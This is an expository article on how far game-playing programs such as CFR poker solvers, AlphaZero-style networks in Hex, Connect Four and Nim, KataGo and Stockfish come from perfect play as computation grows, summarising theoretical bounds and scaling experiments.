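KataGo kept losing to new attackers after repeated rounds of extra training, and one attacker still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The solving and search algorithms behind poker and Go programs are proven to lead to optimal play with enough computation, but nearly all real programs fail to meet the conditions of these proofs. Researchers have therefore also made programs larger or given them more time per move, and measured how close they come to perfect play.

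### What the theorems promise

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) has the most precise guarantee. *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information* (2024) gives the standard bound for a single situation after T iterations:

total regret ≤ Δ × √A × √T

Here Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, and A is the number of available actions. Dividing by T shows that average regret shrinks like 1/√T. If both players' average regret over the whole game is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, as *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) explains, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategy. Exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is then at most ε.

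In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2 and A is 3, so the bound on exploitability is about 3.46/√T. It falls to 0.1, the exploitability of the 40/30/30 player, after 1,200 iterations, to 0.05 after 4,800, and to 0.01 after 120,000. If Cepheus's exploitability fell at this rate, a tenfold reduction would take a hundred times as many iterations, or nearly 19 years on the same computers. CFR+ usually converges much faster than its guaranteed rate, so the actual time would probably be shorter.

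The guarantee applies only to the game that the algorithm actually solves, which for most poker programs before Cepheus was an abstraction.

It also requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or the order in which they saw it. Developers sometimes drop this condition to save memory. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) constructs a small game without perfect recall in which CFR can settle on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best guaranteed result, and more iterations don't help. However, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved a bound on regret for one class of such games, and in their experiments dropping perfect recall saved a lot of memory and increased regret only slightly.

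Self-play without regret minimisation may not converge. If two copies of a rock-paper-scissors program each learn to beat the other's current strategy, they can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever, and each of those strategies loses 1 point per game to its best response. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) warns that ordinary single-player learning algorithms can fail this way and produce strategies that are as exploitable as possible.

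The best-known guarantee for tree search is that UCT, a search rule closely related to AlphaZero's, eventually finds the best move. UCT adds a bonus to each move's average score, and the bonus grows slowly while the move goes unvisited, so with unlimited time the search visits every move infinitely many times.

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which the number of visits UCT needs to find the best move is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the tree's depth. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst cases don't explain why UCT works well in Go with a limited number of visits. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict how close a program will be to optimal play after a realistic search.

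### Hex on boards of different sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so the paper set perfect play at 0 Elo and measured how far below it each network was.

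The best rating for a given amount of training followed a similar curve on every board. It stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off close to zero. In the rising part of the curve, a program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for near-perfect play by seven.

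Search could replace some of the training. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed about one fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating.

Curves fitted to small boards also predicted results on larger ones well. If the trend continued, near-perfect play on an 11×11 board would take 49 times as much computation as on 9×9. But MoHex can't play perfectly on an 11×11 board, so it couldn't be used for the same check.

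Jones describes the best networks as on par with perfect play because they scored about evenly against MoHex over 128 games. The first player has a theoretical win in Hex, so a perfect opponent always wins when it moves first. An even score therefore means the network won nearly all its games as first player. Even if it won all 64, its true failure rate could be as high as about 4.6%, with 95% confidence.

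When MoHex moves second, its position is already lost, so every move is equally good in theory. The match tests the network only against the defences MoHex chooses, and a program trained to beat the network might find better ones. Jones also uses a rating of −50 as the threshold for near-perfect play when comparing training times. A network with that rating would score 43% against a perfect opponent, losing about one in seven of the games it should win.

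### Larger networks in Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, compared networks of different sizes in Connect Four, where a solver provides perfect play, and Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They gave every network 300 visits per move. With enough training, playing strength rose as a power of network size:

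strength ∝ (number of parameters)^0.88

The Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of strength. On this scale, a network ten times larger gained about 350 points, and ten times as much training computation, with the network size chosen to suit it, added about 220. The exponents relating strength to network size and computation were almost identical in the two games.

The largest Connect Four networks finished within 10 Elo points of the solver. The first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play, so the solver wins every game in which it moves first. If each side moved first in half the games, the networks scored at least about 97% in the games in which they moved first. A draw counts as half a point, so they may have failed to win up to about 6% of those games.

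The same networks did much worse on positions from random games. Neumann and Gros compared the networks' move probabilities and evaluations with the solver's. Larger networks gave somewhat better move probabilities, but all remained far from the solver's choices. The evaluations improved slightly as the networks grew, then got worse. This test was stricter than the matches because the networks couldn't search and only the fastest win or the slowest loss counted as correct.

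A later paper by the same researchers, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), suggests why rating and accuracy can diverge. They checked the networks' evaluations of positions from Connect Four self-play. Larger networks were more accurate, but all of them made larger errors in rarer positions, even though exhaustive search can solve those positions faster than common ones. A program can therefore do very well in its usual games and remain weak in rare positions, which an informed opponent could seek out.

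### Where larger networks play worse

In checkers and Oware, a mancala game closely related to awari, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the fall doesn't mean the networks had reached perfect play. The problem must be in the training, because a larger network can represent every strategy a smaller one can.

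In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the large Oware networks had trouble because they received the number of stones in each pit as an integer. Their 2024 paper proposes a different explanation. Oware and checkers boards empty as the game goes on, so many games reach the same few late positions. Large networks became better at evaluating these positions but worse at evaluating openings. Early in training, the largest Oware network learned to evaluate openings, but it later lost some of that ability.

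This is a poor tradeoff, because a short search can play most late positions correctly without the network. But this explanation is incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

### Nim, where an exact rule is hard to learn

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule gives the best move in every position. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, written in binary:

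```
1 = 0001
3 = 0011
5 = 0101
5 = 0101
9 = 1001
```

If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. Here the first, third and fourth columns contain an odd number, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. This leaves two, or 0010, and gives every column an even number of ones.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its rating against earlier versions of itself rose in all three games, though it stalled in the largest. They then checked how often the network correctly identified positions as won or lost:

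| Heaps | Positions in the game | Correct evaluations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did no better than guessing. Its rating had risen because it beat earlier versions of itself, which doesn't require evaluating positions well in general.

Search didn't always make up for this. In the five-heap position above, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. The search visited the winning move about once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million, so the guarantee of unlimited visits to every move was of little use. By then it had run more than a thousand simulations for each of the game's 3,840 positions and still hadn't found the winning move.

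In a six-heap position, where the network was less confident in its wrong choice, the search did find the winning move. That move had more than half the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after 4.2 million.

Zhou and Riis attribute the failures mainly to parity. Changing a single counter can reverse the result, so a network can't evaluate a position from part of the board. To test this, they replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for each five-heap position. The table chose correct moves about twice as often as the network, but its evaluations were no better. The experiment therefore supports their explanation for moves but not for evaluations.

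The researchers also tried a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and the best strategy is always to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training, but the strategy is so simple that the result doesn't isolate parity as the cause of the program's difficulty with ordinary Nim. The researchers mostly tested one type of network and do not claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim.

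They distinguish a "champion", which always gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in every position. Suppose a Nim game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A champion only has to remove the heap of two, because every later move takes exactly one counter and the win is automatic. An expert would also have to know who is winning with any number of heaps left. A champion has zero exploitability, so errors in positions it can always avoid don't count against it.

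### Giving a chess engine twice the time

In chess, perfect play is unknown, but testers can match an engine against a copy of itself that has more time. The computer chess website rebel13.nl published results from many such matches in October 2021. Stockfish 14 scored 55.1% with four seconds per move against a copy with two, and 53.4% with sixteen seconds against eight. The table compares Stockfish 14 with Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about 1,000 points lower. The last column is calculated from the scores and draw rates.

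| Engine | Seconds per move | Rating gain | Draws | Slower copy's wins per loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 14 | 2 against 1 | 38 | 84.1% | 5.2 |
| Stockfish 14 | 4 against 2 | 35 | 83.4% | 4.2 |
| Stockfish 14 | 8 against 4 | 15 | 88.4% | 2.2 |
| Stockfish 14 | 16 against 8 | 24 | 89.2% | 4.4 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2 against 1 | 121 | 39.2% | 3.6 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 16 against 8 | 112 | 44.0% | 3.5 |

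Stockfish gained far fewer Elo points than Fruit from each doubling of thinking time, mostly because more of its games were drawn. In games with a winner, the copy with more time usually won at least as large a share in the Stockfish matches as in the Fruit matches. With 89.2% of games drawn, a copy that won all the rest would still have gained only 38 points.

A contributor to the TalkChess forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* found the same effect with the engine Gaviota. The gain from doubling processor time shrank much less when he left out draws.

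The Stockfish figures are too uncertain to show a trend in wins per loss. The sixteen-second copy played only 1,000 games against four opponents, and about one in nine of its games against the eight-second copy had a winner.

Even with draws left out, the results don't show how close Stockfish was to perfect play, because a higher draw rate could mean that the copies make fewer losing mistakes or, as in Uski's test, only that they miss the same ones. But the eight-second copy, running on a single processor core, lost nearly 9% of its games to the sixteen-second copy, so it made a losing mistake in at least that many, unless some of the openings were already lost.

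Engines have since become much more efficient. According to the Stockfish developers, version 17 matches the quality of version 14 at least six times as fast, equivalent to more than two and a half doublings of speed. In announcing Stockfish 18, they report a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17, with four times as many game pairs won as lost. So version 17 still had room to improve under those test conditions. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, another TalkChess thread, Blass writes that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, but gives no measurements. Another contributor notes that gains must shrink once an engine has enough time to play nearly perfectly.

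Forum members have also tried to find where the gains would stop. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller ran time-doubling matches of 3,000 games each with Komodo 9.3, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Kai Laskos extrapolated the results in *Doubling of time control* and estimated that the gain would reach zero, with 100% draws, at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800. Even if that estimate were right, it would show only where Komodo stops gaining against itself, and a different engine might still beat it.

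Another way to test how much an engine can still gain is to give it exact knowledge. Stockfish's developers measured the benefit of adding tablebases for all endings with up to six pieces. According to *Useful data*, version 8 gained 15.8 Elo points and version 15 only 2.7. Without the tables, version 15 therefore rarely got a worse result because of an endgame error they could have corrected, at least against the opponents in the test. The tables can't correct mistakes made with more than six pieces on the board.

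### Worst-case loss as programs grow

The rating gains in Hex, Connect Four and chess are evidence about typical play, but results from poker and Go show that other measures don't always improve with more computation. When solvers ran for longer on one poker abstraction, exact exploitability in the full game eventually rose. When KataGo searched for longer in exactly solved endgames, its share of correct moves first rose and then fell. More search also reduced KataGo's losses to the cyclic attacker, but those losses give only a lower bound on its exploitability.

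A direct test would be to train programs of increasing size and calculate the exact exploitability of each. Recent studies come close in games small enough for that calculation. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran several learning methods for 2,000 iterations each with matched settings. Programs trained with a new method, VRPO, were at least 15% less exploitable than the others and needed only about 5% more computation. All the methods used the same network design, so the gain came from the algorithm, and the study does not show whether a larger network would help. For larger games, where exact calculation was not feasible, the study used head-to-head results.

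*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) studies programs that learn an abstraction of a game and search within it. It compares how exploitable a program is when it solves the whole abstract game with how exploitable it is when it stops searching earlier and uses a learned estimate from there. A poor abstraction can cause mistakes late in the game, and the learned estimate may avoid some of them. Looking further ahead is therefore not always better if the program's model of the game is wrong.

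None of these experiments shows how exploitability changes with network size. Even less is known about games too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, where researchers usually track results against chosen opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that programs that are easy to exploit can still score well against those opponents.

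Sokota and colleagues plotted the rating of the Stratego program Ataraxos against training computation, using a fixed reference opponent. Training took one week on 16 graphics processors and cost about one five-hundredth as much as an earlier program that had not reached the level of top humans. The comparison shows that a better method can matter far more than scale for playing strength, but not whether Ataraxos became less exploitable as its rating rose.
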